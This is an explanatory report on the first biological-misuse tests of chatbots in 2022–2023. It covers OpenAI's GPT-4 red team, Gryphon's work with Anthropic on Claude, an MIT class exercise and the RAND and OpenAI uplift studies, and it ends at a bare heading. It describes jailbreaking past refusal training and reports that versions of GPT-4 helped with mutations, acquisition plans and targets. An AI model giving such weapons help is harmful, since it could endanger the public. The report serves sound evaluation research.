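# The first tests of chatbots for biological misuse, 2022–2023: who ran them, what they found and who started them

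## What were the first biological misuse tests of chatbots?

Between August 2022 and January 2024, a handful of organizations tested whether AI chatbots could help someone make and use a biological weapon. The chatbots ran on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a typed request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recruited outside experts to test its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic, a rival company, worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biodefense contractor, to test its Claude model in the first half of 2023. A class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour questioning several public chatbots. RAND, a policy research institute, and OpenAI then compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet.

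These tests all concerned biological misuse, which means using biological knowledge or materials to cause harm deliberately, especially by making and releasing a pathogen or toxin. People have used the results to argue about how dangerous chatbots are. They also disagree about who started the tests, since both people who work in biodefense and people who build AI had reasons to want them.

### How a model learns to refuse

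Developers build a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the sources as public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. Such text includes a good deal of biology without anyone adding it on purpose. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, says OpenAI removed erotic content and, where feasible, personal information.

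The second stage, fine-tuning, turns a text predictor into an assistant. Human trainers write good answers for the model to imitate. They also rank several of its answers from best to worst, and the rankings train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Further training then pushes the model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The model learns to refuse at this stage, because OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to grade answers automatically, using a written rubric to sort them into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive one, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training rewarded refusals of harmful requests, and it rewarded answers to requests known to be safe so that the model would not refuse everything.

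Fine-tuning of this kind changes a model's behavior more than its knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training with human feedback. Those exams did not cover weapons, but the result suggests that a model can retain knowledge it has been trained not to share. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, can bring that knowledge out. Developers therefore add filters and monitoring around the model, which together with refusal training make up its safeguards.

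When a chatbot refuses a request, the tester learns something about its safeguards but little about the underlying model's knowledge. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested GPT-4 for military and security risks, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she worked largely with a "non-safety" version to test the limits of its knowledge. Safeguards can also fail after release, and someone could remove them entirely by retraining a leaked model. Testers also lose time to refusals. In the study behind OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), participants using the standard GPT-4 spent a fair part of their sessions trying to get around them.

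"Without safeguards" has meant different things in different tests. GPT-4's testers had an early version with minimal protections, and later versions with protections still in development. OpenAI did not focus on the raw pre-trained model because its experts found it hard to use effectively. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the experts who worked with the company used a secure interface without the monitoring that covers the public product. They still had to learn to jailbreak the model, which suggests that it had refusal training. For its 2024 study, OpenAI prepared a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave it only to vetted experts. The MIT students in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) used unmodified public chatbots. Results from these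 tests are not directly comparable, because testing a model with fewer safeguards comes closer to measuring its full capability, while testing a public chatbot shows what an ordinary user could get at the time.

### Red-teaming, uplift and baseline

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find out what harm it could be made to do. OpenAI used the term more broadly in its system card, to also include stress tests and probing for odd failures.

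A company that wants to know whether its chatbot would help burglars could hire a locksmith to pose as one and coax the chatbot into explaining how to open a common lock. This is called red-teaming. It can show that the chatbot will give the instructions, but not that burglars are any better off, because the same instructions may be on video sites. To test that, the company could recruit twenty people who have never picked a lock, and give ten of them a search engine and the other ten the search engine and the chatbot. The first group is the baseline, the comparison without the model. Uplift is how much better people do at the task with the model than with the tools they already had. If four people in the first group open the lock and six in the second group do, the uplift is two more successes in ten, though with so few volunteers, luck could easily produce a gap of that size.

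In a written statement to a US Senate forum, Gryphon Scientific's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, said of his own firm's work that red-teaming alone could not determine whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library (Casagrande 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*).

OpenAI's 2024 study had a proper control group. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students, then randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Graders scored the written answers without knowing which participants had used the model. OpenAI said that with 25 people in each of the four resulting groups, the study could detect only very large effects.

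Two studies that both have a baseline are still not necessarily comparable. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasted RAND's small groups, which produced a plan for an attack, with OpenAI's individuals, who looked for key pieces of information about a defined scenario. The time allowed also differed, from five-hour sessions in OpenAI's study to up to two days for a plan in the later trials in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). All of these studies graded text. They did not test the separate, disputed question of whether a novice would then fail in the lab for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with hands-on practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

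### The stages of an attack

OpenAI's 2024 study divided the creation of a biological threat into choosing an agent (ideation), obtaining it (acquisition), producing enough of it (magnification), putting it into a form suitable for release (formulation) and releasing it. The questions Gryphon wrote for Anthropic covered much the same stages, with separate questions at the end on delivery, on targets and timing, and on achieving the intended effect. The students in the MIT exercise asked only about the earlier stages of conception, design and acquisition.

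A finding that a model "helps with biological weapons" means little unless we know which stage of this path it helped with, and whom. A trained biologist may need no help growing a microbe but, as Casagrande noted, would have had no formal training in formulation or in planning a release. Someone without scientific training could get stuck much earlier.

The stages also depend on one another, so failure at one can undo success at the others. If a model gets each of the five stages right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a novice who trusts every answer will get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure would be lower, since each stage contains many steps. A user who can recognize a wrong answer can ask again and will do better. OpenAI partly accounted for this dependence in its scoring by giving participants who missed a step no credit for later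 steps in the same section.

According to OpenAI's system card, an attacker needs, as well as information, materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make hard to get.

### Biodefense, biosecurity and AI safety

The people involved came from biodefense, biosecurity and AI safety, which outsiders tend to confuse. Biodefense is government-led work to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks, and it includes government contractors such as Gryphon. Biosecurity is the wider field of preventing accidental or deliberate biological harm, and it includes universities and nonprofits. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist behind the class exercise, belongs to this field; he also had posts at two nonprofits, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation. The AI safety community consists of researchers, nonprofits and company staff who try to keep AI systems from causing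 serious harm. Many of them see biology as one of several dangers, which also include cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Two sets of ideas connect AI safety with parts of biosecurity. One is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. It first became known for supporting global health charities, and many of its members later turned to pandemics and AI.

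Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, for instance from human extinction, is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be very valuable. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such effects well enough to act on them, and that present suffering should take priority. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and many biosecurity specialists are neither. But longtermists have a reason to worry about both engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so they might think of testing AI for pandemic risks sooner than a government biodefense office would.

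### The tests in order

A well-known precursor used drug-design software rather than a chatbot. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) described how a thought experiment about misusing the software became a working computer demonstration. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software normally avoided toxic molecules, but when its developers had it seek them instead, it proposed some 40,000 substances overnight.

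The chatbot tests began when OpenAI recruited experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 people eventually took part, in fields from law to nuclear risk, so biology was a small part of the work. Anthropic's July 2023 post did not name the "top biosecurity experts" who had worked with it. The link to Gryphon comes from Casagrande's statement, in which he said his firm began working with AI developers in February 2023. RAND ran a study with Gryphon's help and reported on it twice. It announced the preliminary report in October 2023 in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). It announced the final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in January 2024 in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

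| Date | Who tested | Model | Baseline | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Outside experts recruited by OpenAI | Pre-release versions of GPT-4 | Some questions also put to search engines | OpenAI's system card, March 2023 |
| About February to July 2023 | Gryphon Scientific, with Anthropic | Claude, without public monitoring | None reported | Anthropic's post, July 26, 2023; Casagrande's statement, December 6, 2023 |
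| June 2023 | Three groups in an MIT class | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and others | None | Paper by Soice and colleagues |
| 2023 | Teams of researchers, for RAND with Gryphon | A frontier model | Teams with the internet only | Preliminary report, October 2023; final report by Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 |
| Published January 31, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students, for OpenAI with Gryphon | GPT-4, standard and research-only | Participants with the internet only | Study by OpenAI |

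The efforts in the top three rows, which first raised the alarm, had no controlled baseline. Gryphon appears in three of the five rows, so the five efforts were not independent of each other.

### Five ways to have "started" a test

One person can think of a test while others fund it, run it, provide access to the model and decide what to publish. "Initiator" should mean whoever thought of the test and asked for it to be done. Journalists and companies tend to credit whoever is most visible, often the tester or the publisher.

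According to the MIT paper, Esvelt conceived the study, Emily Soice and Michael Specter supervised it, and students without a scientific background questioned the chatbots. The chatbots were already open to the public, so the study did not need a company's permission. For OpenAI's 2024 study, Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks and scoring rubrics, trained the participants and graded the answers. OpenAI supplied the models and published the results, with Casagrande among the authors.

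There is less evidence about who started the Claude tests. Casagrande wrote that Anthropic "originally approached us to red-team the models," so Anthropic made the request. It is unclear whether the idea arose inside the company, since an adviser or funder could have urged it to approach Gryphon. Gryphon wrote the questions, so it may have turned a vague request into a specific test.

The funder's role is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because a funder can shape a test without being listed as an author. The developer's role in granting access is easier to trace and carries more power. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so OpenAI could have blocked the GPT-4 tests no matter who proposed them.

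The developer usually controls publication as well. In biology it has a legitimate reason to withhold details, because spreading true information can create risks, known as information hazards. Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher credited with the system card's work on weapons proliferation, said the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, praised the card's breadth but told Gaulkin that internal testing can also put pressure on an organization to "shove things under the rug."

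## How was GPT-4 tested for biological risk before its release?

OpenAI gave outside experts early versions of GPT-4, asked them to find out what harm the model could do, changed the model, and had them try again. Biology was one of many subjects they tested. OpenAI reported the results in its system card of March 2023, in a short section on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. That section, written by OpenAI itself, is still the main account of the biological testing.

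### Six months of testing and fixing

OpenAI began recruiting its 50 or more experts in August 2022. They came mainly from 13 fields, including education, chemistry and what OpenAI called "biorisk." The company spent the six months before launch on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model, and had started some safety testing earlier, on unfinished versions.

OpenAI started with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, had people test those areas, and revised the guess as results came in. When it added a new layer of protection, it ran another round of testing. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for hate speech and similar material, told the news site Sifted that he wrote prompts, reported harmful answers to OpenAI, and tried again after the company had dealt with the problem.

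*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen testers, provides the best evidence on the scale of the work. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, which comes to 500 to 2,000 hours for 50 people. If OpenAI had split the time evenly among its 13 fields, biology would have received roughly 40 to 150 hours. The real figure could be well outside that range, because OpenAI did not say how many of the experts worked on biology.

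We also don't know what instructions the biology experts received. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* quotes an email in which OpenAI encouraged one tester, the startup founder Nathan Labenz, to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products." The weapons experts may have had a narrower brief. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a later description of the company's general practice, distinguishes open-ended testing, which looks for unknown risks, from structured testing, which can specify the subjects, the threats and the format for reporting findings. Open-ended testing is better at finding surprises, but its results are hard to combine because each tester asks different questions.

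### Which GPT-4 the experts used

The GPT-4 System Card focuses on two versions of the model. OpenAI fine-tuned "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions but gave it minimal protections. It fine-tuned "GPT-4-launch," the version it released, to be more helpful and less harmful. The outside experts used GPT-4-early and precursors to GPT-4-launch. For GPT-4-launch itself, OpenAI mentioned only internal adversarial testing on March 10, 2023, four days before the release.

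OpenAI did not focus on the base model, which the experts had found hard to use. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if someone types a question, it may produce more questions. A biologist with no experience of such models could spend much of a session just getting it to answer. Ahmad and colleagues also cautioned that models without later training are harder to use and less helpful, so they generally do not show the full extent of what is possible. A test of the base model could therefore have made GPT-4 look less capable than it was.

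GPT-4-early was a sensible choice for finding out what the model knew, since it refused fewer questions. But the tests did not establish an upper limit on what someone could get from GPT-4. OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model on their own material, from the system card. John Burden, the Cambridge researcher, told Gaulkin that if the base version became public, people with enough resources could fine-tune it on more chemistry knowledge and might do more harm.

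The model also improved during the testing period. OpenAI noted that the final model could handle longer texts and solve some problems better than the versions it had given the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The biology experts also worked with pre-release versions, so their results could understate what the final model would do for someone who got past its refusals.

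OpenAI did not say which version of GPT-4 produced each of the weapons findings. It wrote that it would often describe GPT-4-early when discussing risks, because that version showed the risks with few protections. The one exchange printed in the weapons section, however, came from GPT-4-launch, the released version. A tester asked where to find genetic data on a toxin, and the model named a public database. OpenAI added that the information was already online and was not specific enough to recreate anything dangerous. The released model evidently still answered some biology questions that sounded alarming.

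### What the experts found

The experts explored whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse an unconventional weapon. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to let someone do this, but that it could change the information available to such a person. The company thought the main risk was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information and compile it in a form a non-expert could understand. It thought this would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

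The system card gives more specific findings in a few paragraphs, often without saying which kind of weapon they concerned.

| Finding | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 could identify mutations that alter a microbe's ability to cause disease | Biological |
| It readily reworked some published biochemical compounds, including harmful ones | Chemical, biological or both |
| Testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances | Chemical, biological or both |
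| It could criticize a user's plan for acquiring materials | Not stated |
| It gave useful information about premises, equipment and companies | Not stated |
| It described common routes to weapons, including past attempts that succeeded | Not stated |
| It could suggest vulnerable public targets | Not stated |
| It could list the basic components of a radiological weapon | Radiological |
| It was more likely to be vague or wrong when asked for multi-step instructions | Radiological and biochemical, as examples |

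Only the finding on mutations is plainly about biology, and it is hard to interpret. Scientists publish mutations of this kind because people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks need to know about them. If GPT-4 repeated published results, it did roughly what a good literature search would do. It would be more worrying if it had correctly predicted effects that nobody had published. OpenAI did not say which it did, or how often its answers were right. It seems more likely that GPT-4 repeated published results, since the testers failed to get it to come up with new substances and OpenAI's own conclusion was about public information.

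GPT-4 could also point out flaws in a user's acquisition plan. Search engines in 2022 could return pages about a subject but could not do this. A person would normally have needed a knowledgeable colleague, who might have reported them to the police. OpenAI said only that attackers "may benefit" from this ability. It did not report how good the criticism was or whether anyone had compared it with an expert's.

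The failure to design new substances appears to conflict with Murgia's article. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told her that GPT-4 had proposed a possible chemical weapon when he asked for one. He had connected the model to outside sources of information, including scientific papers. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI described a similar test in which a tester linked GPT-4 to chemistry software and a web search, and started with a harmless drug.

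These accounts may be compatible. The weapons section seems mostly to describe GPT-4 working alone, whereas in White's test outside tools may have done much of the chemistry. Suggesting a compound is also easier than designing one that works, and Murgia did not report that anyone had checked whether White's would work. Neither she nor OpenAI described an equivalent test with biological design software, so we can't assume that the chemistry result applies to pathogens. Gaulkin could not find out whether any of the expert testers had access to the add-ons that OpenAI released after GPT-4's launch.

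According to OpenAI, the experts also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions, or contained factual errors that could sabotage or delay an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the mistakes often looked persuasive.

This last point complicates OpenAI's view that people without scientific training would benefit most. An expert can usually spot a wrong answer and ask again, but someone without that training may not notice and could spend weeks on a step that could never work. This may matter little for short factual questions, because the user can check the answer elsewhere. It matters much more for long procedures, which is also where GPT-4 was weakest.

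OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and data to improve the protections in the released model, and collected extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content in general, but gave no separate figure for biology. Lauren Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer while they were testing the model, which is some evidence that the fixes worked in their areas.

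### The comparison with search engines

The most important claim in the weapons section is that GPT-4 saved testers time. They chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that they finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, "without sacrificing information accuracy."

The comparison is weak as published. OpenAI did not give the number of questions or testers, or any times or scores. It also did not say what counted as finishing, or who judged accuracy and how. Its description fits very different results. With ten questions, for example, the average saving would be 40 minutes if GPT-4 saved five minutes on eight of them and three hours on the other two. The average would be about 2 hours 42 minutes if it saved three hours on nine and five minutes on one.

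The system card also reports the results for all four kinds of weapon together, so readers cannot tell how much of the savings of several hours, if any, came from biological questions.

The order of the searches could also have affected the time savings. If a tester researched a question with a search engine before asking GPT-4, they would already know what a good answer looked like and would finish sooner the second time. Researchers normally avoid this by varying the order or giving the two tools to different people. OpenAI did not say whether the testers did either. The testers also picked the questions, and may have favored ones they expected a chatbot to answer well. That would have been reasonable if they were looking for the worst case, but it would make the time savings a poor guide to GPT-4's usual performance.

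OpenAI chose its testers for their research or experience in the areas of risk, and it described no test on people without scientific training. Its statement that GPT-4 would be most useful to such people was therefore an inference. The inference is plausible, because experts already know where to look and have less to gain from a chatbot. But experts can also discard bad answers quickly, so a novice could save less time than they did, or lose time.

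Even an accurate measurement of hours saved would not show whether the model helped more people finish a task. A serious attempt to make a biological weapon would take far longer than a few hours, so saving an afternoon of reading would hardly matter to someone determined to finish, but it could matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise have given up. To detect that effect, a study would need to count how many people complete a task with and without the model. Burden told Gaulkin that he found the reduction in research time worrying but was unsure whether research was an attacker's biggest obstacle.

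Gaulkin wrote that "there was no rigorous testing comparing the speed of queries" between GPT-4 and other methods. He wrote this while describing Kahn's work, so he may have meant only her tests. If he meant the whole exercise, the search-engine comparison was probably informal.

OpenAI documented some of its other tests more fully. It listed several of ARC's tasks, described the software around the model, and said which further experiments ARC would need to run before anyone could make a reliable judgment. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers a later model, divided the testing into phases and reported 65 testers in the fourth. Outsiders have had little chance to learn more about GPT-4's testing, since none of the testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of specific tests. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI usually asks its testers to sign nondisclosure agreements covering some details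 of their findings.

The comparison is best read as experts reporting that GPT-4 sometimes made their research much faster. This is believable because the model was good at compiling scattered public information, but the comparison does not measure uplift. OpenAI wrote that the testers assessed what the model could do, and that their work was not meant to assess how likely anyone was to use it to develop a weapon. The company did not publish a controlled study of biological uplift until January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release.

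### What Kahn and Lim made of it

Kahn, the research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, studies how AI could make accidental conflict between countries more or less likely. She gave one of the few detailed accounts by a tester on the security side. She told Gaulkin that she had spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4, the bottom of the range in Murgia's article. She tested it on disinformation, hacking and the corruption of data that military systems rely on, looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google.

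She found the step-by-step detail of the answers "a little bit novel," but said, "I didn't think it was that scary." She thought much of the risk came from malicious people who existed anyway, and that GPT-4 would be another tool for them. She did not expect the model by itself to do much to help individuals get around export controls or gain privileged knowledge.

Kahn sounded more surprised when she spoke to Murgia two weeks later. She said she had asked how someone might use the technology in a cyberattack on military systems, and had not expected such a detailed guide. The two accounts are consistent, since she could be impressed by the detail and still doubt that it gave attackers much they lacked. Her opinion is useful evidence about the model's general value to attackers, but it is weak evidence about biology because she is not a biologist and neither article describes her asking GPT-4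 about pathogens.

She thought the testing was worthwhile as an exploratory exercise, partly because it got policymakers and technologists talking to one another. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that this kind of testing needed to go further (Marketplace, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*).

Yong-Bee Lim, who was not among the testers OpenAI named, addressed biological risk more directly in his comments on the system card. Lim was deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research organization. He told Gaulkin he was glad OpenAI had pointed out that an attacker needs more than information. He also noticed that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials, such as developing and optimizing a pathogen and finding a way to distribute it.

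Lim's reading fits the published findings. The work on mutations and acquisition belongs to the early stages of an attack, and the suggestions about targets belong to the end. OpenAI did not report any success at producing a pathogen in quantity or preparing it for release, the stages where an attacker would most need practical skill. The model may have failed at those stages, or OpenAI may have decided not to describe what it could do. It probably failed, since GPT-4's multi-step instructions were poor, but OpenAI's examples of that weakness were a radiological device and a biochemical compound, and none involved a living microbe.

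## Who were the GPT-4 testers, and how were they found?

OpenAI said that more than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, some of them in biorisk, but its published list has 41 names. The Financial Times described the jobs of 14 testers, none of whom is a biologist. OpenAI said it had approached the testers, though at least one asked to join.

### The names on the list

OpenAI listed testers alphabetically in the acknowledgments of the GPT-4 technical report, without their fields or employers. It added that taking part did not mean endorsing its policies or its plans for releasing the model. At least ten testers are missing from the list, and the acknowledgments give no reason.

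The best source on who the testers were is the set of 14 short profiles that Murgia published with her Financial Times article. Ten of the people profiled worked or studied at a university or college. The other four were Kahn; a lawyer in Nairobi; the founder of a human rights nonprofit; and Nathan Labenz, whose company makes video software. Most of the 14 specialized in subjects far from weapons, such as hate speech, gender bias or teaching. Three had evident expertise in chemistry or security.

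| Tester | Employer | Field | Known testing of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew White | University of Rochester | Computational chemistry, with an interest in drug design | Chemical compounds, using outside tools |
| Lauren Kahn | Council on Foreign Relations | Military uses of AI and the risk of accidental conflict | Disinformation, hacking and corrupted military data |
| Heather Frase | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | AI in intelligence work, and trials of major defense systems | Help with crime, according to CSET |

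The table is probably incomplete. Gaulkin wrote that other testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but he did not name them. Murgia could profile only people who were willing to talk to a newspaper, and weapons specialists may be less willing than most.

White comes closest to biology, since drug designers need to know how compounds act in the body, but the tests he described were about chemicals. Labenz said the early model would discuss mass-casualty attacks, including biological ones, over many exchanges. He had studied chemistry at university and had no evident background in pathogens. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist behind the class exercise, consulted for OpenAI but is not on the list.

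None of these accounts links a named tester to the biological work. The biorisk experts could be among the 27 people on OpenAI's list whom Murgia did not profile, or among the testers OpenAI left off it.

It would help to know what kind of experts the testers were, because "biorisk" covers several professions. A virologist could judge whether a mutation GPT-4 suggested would have the claimed effect, while an arms control specialist might know that the question was sensitive but be unable to check the answer. OpenAI's finding that the model could identify mutations affecting disease is much stronger if someone with a virologist's expertise checked it.

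### How OpenAI chose them

According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI "reached out to researchers and industry professionals" in the fields it wanted to cover. It chose the fields first, for reasons that included risks already seen in AI systems and growing interest from users, and then picked people for their earlier research or experience in those fields. This fits Gaulkin's report that OpenAI invited Kahn to assess how GPT-4 might add to the risk of accidental conflict, which is Kahn's own subject.

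Growing interest from users probably explains why OpenAI tested fields such as law and education, but it is an unlikely reason to test for biorisk. Risks already seen in AI systems may be the reason, if OpenAI had in mind the drug-design software that proposed toxic molecules earlier in 2022. OpenAI said it also considered other factors but did not list them. The system card does not identify who at the company, or advising it, decided to include biology.

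OpenAI acknowledged that the testers were more likely than the general public to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia found that they lived largely in the United States and Europe, and that Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, was the only one from Africa. OpenAI also thought its selection method probably favored the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

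This last admission matters for biology because people at AI firms who already worried about engineered pathogens would look for experts on pathogens. Those experts would then look for ways a model could help someone make one. Their findings could still be right, but the fact that OpenAI tested biology is not independent evidence that biology was one of the largest risks.

Labenz joined the red team another way, through his company, Waymark. In *The Cognitive Revolution's OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast episode from two weeks after GPT-4's release, he said that Waymark had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year and often sent feedback, so OpenAI gave it an early look at the new model in 2022. Labenz was so struck by the model that he asked what safety review OpenAI was doing. OpenAI told him about the red team and let him into its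 channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Labenz joined because he was a keen customer who asked, which shows that selection was looser than the system card suggests, though one case doesn't show that OpenAI took many volunteers. OpenAI later made applying a normal way to become a tester. It accepted applications for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers, until December 1, 2023, and told applicants that as little as five hours a year would be useful.

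### Hours and pay

Most of the testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester who worked the 10 to 40 hours she reported would have earned $1,000 to $4,000. If all 50 testers had earned the same, OpenAI would have spent $50,000 to $200,000 on fees. A photo caption in the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) describes White as a person "paid by OpenAI" to try to make the model do something bad.

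These are small sums for established professionals, so money was probably not the main attraction. For Kahn, the attraction was the contact between policymakers and technologists. The testers also got months of access to a model that the public had not seen.

Labenz doesn't fit Murgia's range. He said he put aside his other projects and tested GPT-4 full-time for two months, which would be several hundred hours. He may have been counting time he spent using it as a customer, or Murgia may have been describing typical testers. Either way, effort varied a great deal between testers, and nobody has reported how many hours the biology experts put in.

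### What Labenz saw of the red team

Labenz gave a fuller and more critical account in November 2023. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, included it in an episode of its podcast. He described the red team as small, with "pretty low engagement among the participants." For a while he wrote about half the posts in the shared channel. He looked up his fellow testers online and found people with real accomplishments, but most did not seem to know how to get good results from a language model.

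That skill mattered more in 2022 than it did later, because the quality of an answer depended heavily on how the user worded the request. Labenz remembered one tester reporting that the new model was no better than GPT-3, which was two generations older. He was sure the tester was using it badly, and he answered such reports by posting rewordings that worked much better. He said OpenAI's staff gave little coaching. They also told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models.

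If the biology experts had the same difficulty, they would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do for a practiced user. Labenz didn't say whether any of the people he had in mind were biologists, but it is plausible that the biology experts had this difficulty too, because OpenAI chose people for their knowledge of a risk, and few pathogen experts would have had much practice with language models at the time.

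There are reasons to be careful with his account. He saw only about the first two months of the testing, and OpenAI told him this was an early part of a longer effort. He had also fallen out with the people running the testing. He became worried that the company's safety work was lagging behind the model's abilities, consulted several friends outside the company, and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI removed him from the program soon afterward.

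In the March 2023 episode he had said only that the program "wound down." He later explained that he had kept the rest to himself because it would have looked like an attack on OpenAI. He also praised much of the company's later safety work and said its staff had promised to run future programs differently. His description of the early red team is probably fair, but it doesn't cover how well the testing went between November 2022 and March 2023.

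### Sarah Shoker's role

Two OpenAI employees had the most visible roles in organizing the tests. The technical report credits Lama Ahmad with leading the expert red-teaming program. It credits Sarah Shoker alone with red-teaming on nonproliferation, international humanitarian law (the rules for conduct in war) and national security. Nonproliferation means stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the biological weapons tests fell within her area. The report also lists her among OpenAI's internal testers and the staff who worked on the system card.

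Shoker's training was in politics. According to *Sarah Shoker Ph D*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory, she taught political science at McMaster University and researched international relations and cybersecurity at the University of Waterloo before joining OpenAI in September 2021. Lawfare's biography, *Sarah Shoker*, describes her as the leader of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied how advanced AI could affect international security. She also co-wrote research on confidence-building measures, which rival governments take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding and accidental war.

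Shoker's background fits the way OpenAI wrote about weapons. The system card uses NATO's definition of proliferation and pays more attention to acquiring equipment and getting around export controls than to laboratory biology. An arms control specialist would naturally ask how someone obtains restricted goods, while a microbiologist might first ask whether the person could grow anything with them. Shoker would have needed others to judge the science.

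It isn't clear how much of the testing she designed. A credit for red-teaming could mean that she chose the questions, recruited the experts, tested the model herself, or did all three. Gaulkin sought comment from the OpenAI researchers who ran the proliferation tests, but they were not available before his article came out.

### Three possible routes

OpenAI could have found its weapons experts through arms-control and security institutes, university science departments, or the effective altruism and AI safety communities.

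There is fairly good evidence that some testers came from security institutes. Kahn worked at one and was invited by OpenAI, and Frase worked at another. The unnamed specialists in chemical weapons and nuclear warheads probably came from such institutes too, though they could have worked at universities or for themselves. Shoker's career would have made it easy for her to find such people, but there is no published account of her recruiting Kahn or Frase.

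OpenAI also recruited university scientists. White is the obvious example on the weapons side, but most of the academics Murgia profiled worked on language, computing or society. José Hernández-Orallo and Lexin Zhou were at the same AI institute in Valencia, and two others were at Carnegie Mellon University. Colleagues may have recommended one another, which is a common way to fill a project quickly. That would help explain the narrow range of backgrounds that OpenAI admitted to.

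AI safety researchers were among the testers. OpenAI sought experts in "long-term AI alignment risks," the danger that advanced systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and it gave the Alignment Research Center early access to the model. Dan Hendrycks, another tester, directed the Center for AI Safety. He had written a well-known test of language models with Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, who are also on the list of testers. OpenAI used that test to measure GPT-4, so all three were already known in OpenAI's field.

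But the known work of these people had little to do with pathogens. The Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself, and Hendrycks spoke to Murgia about the danger of connecting chatbots to other software. Labenz had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, for 15 years, but he joined the red team through his company's business with OpenAI. A tester's interest in AI safety, or a grant to the tester's employer from a funder with that interest, doesn't show how OpenAI found that person.

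On this evidence, the known experts on weapons and chemistry came from security institutes and universities, and the people who studied loss of control came from the AI safety community. The biology experts could have come by any of the three routes. OpenAI called their field "biorisk," but effective altruists and laboratory safety officers both use that word, so it gives little indication of how the experts were found.

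## How did Gryphon Scientific test Anthropic's Claude?

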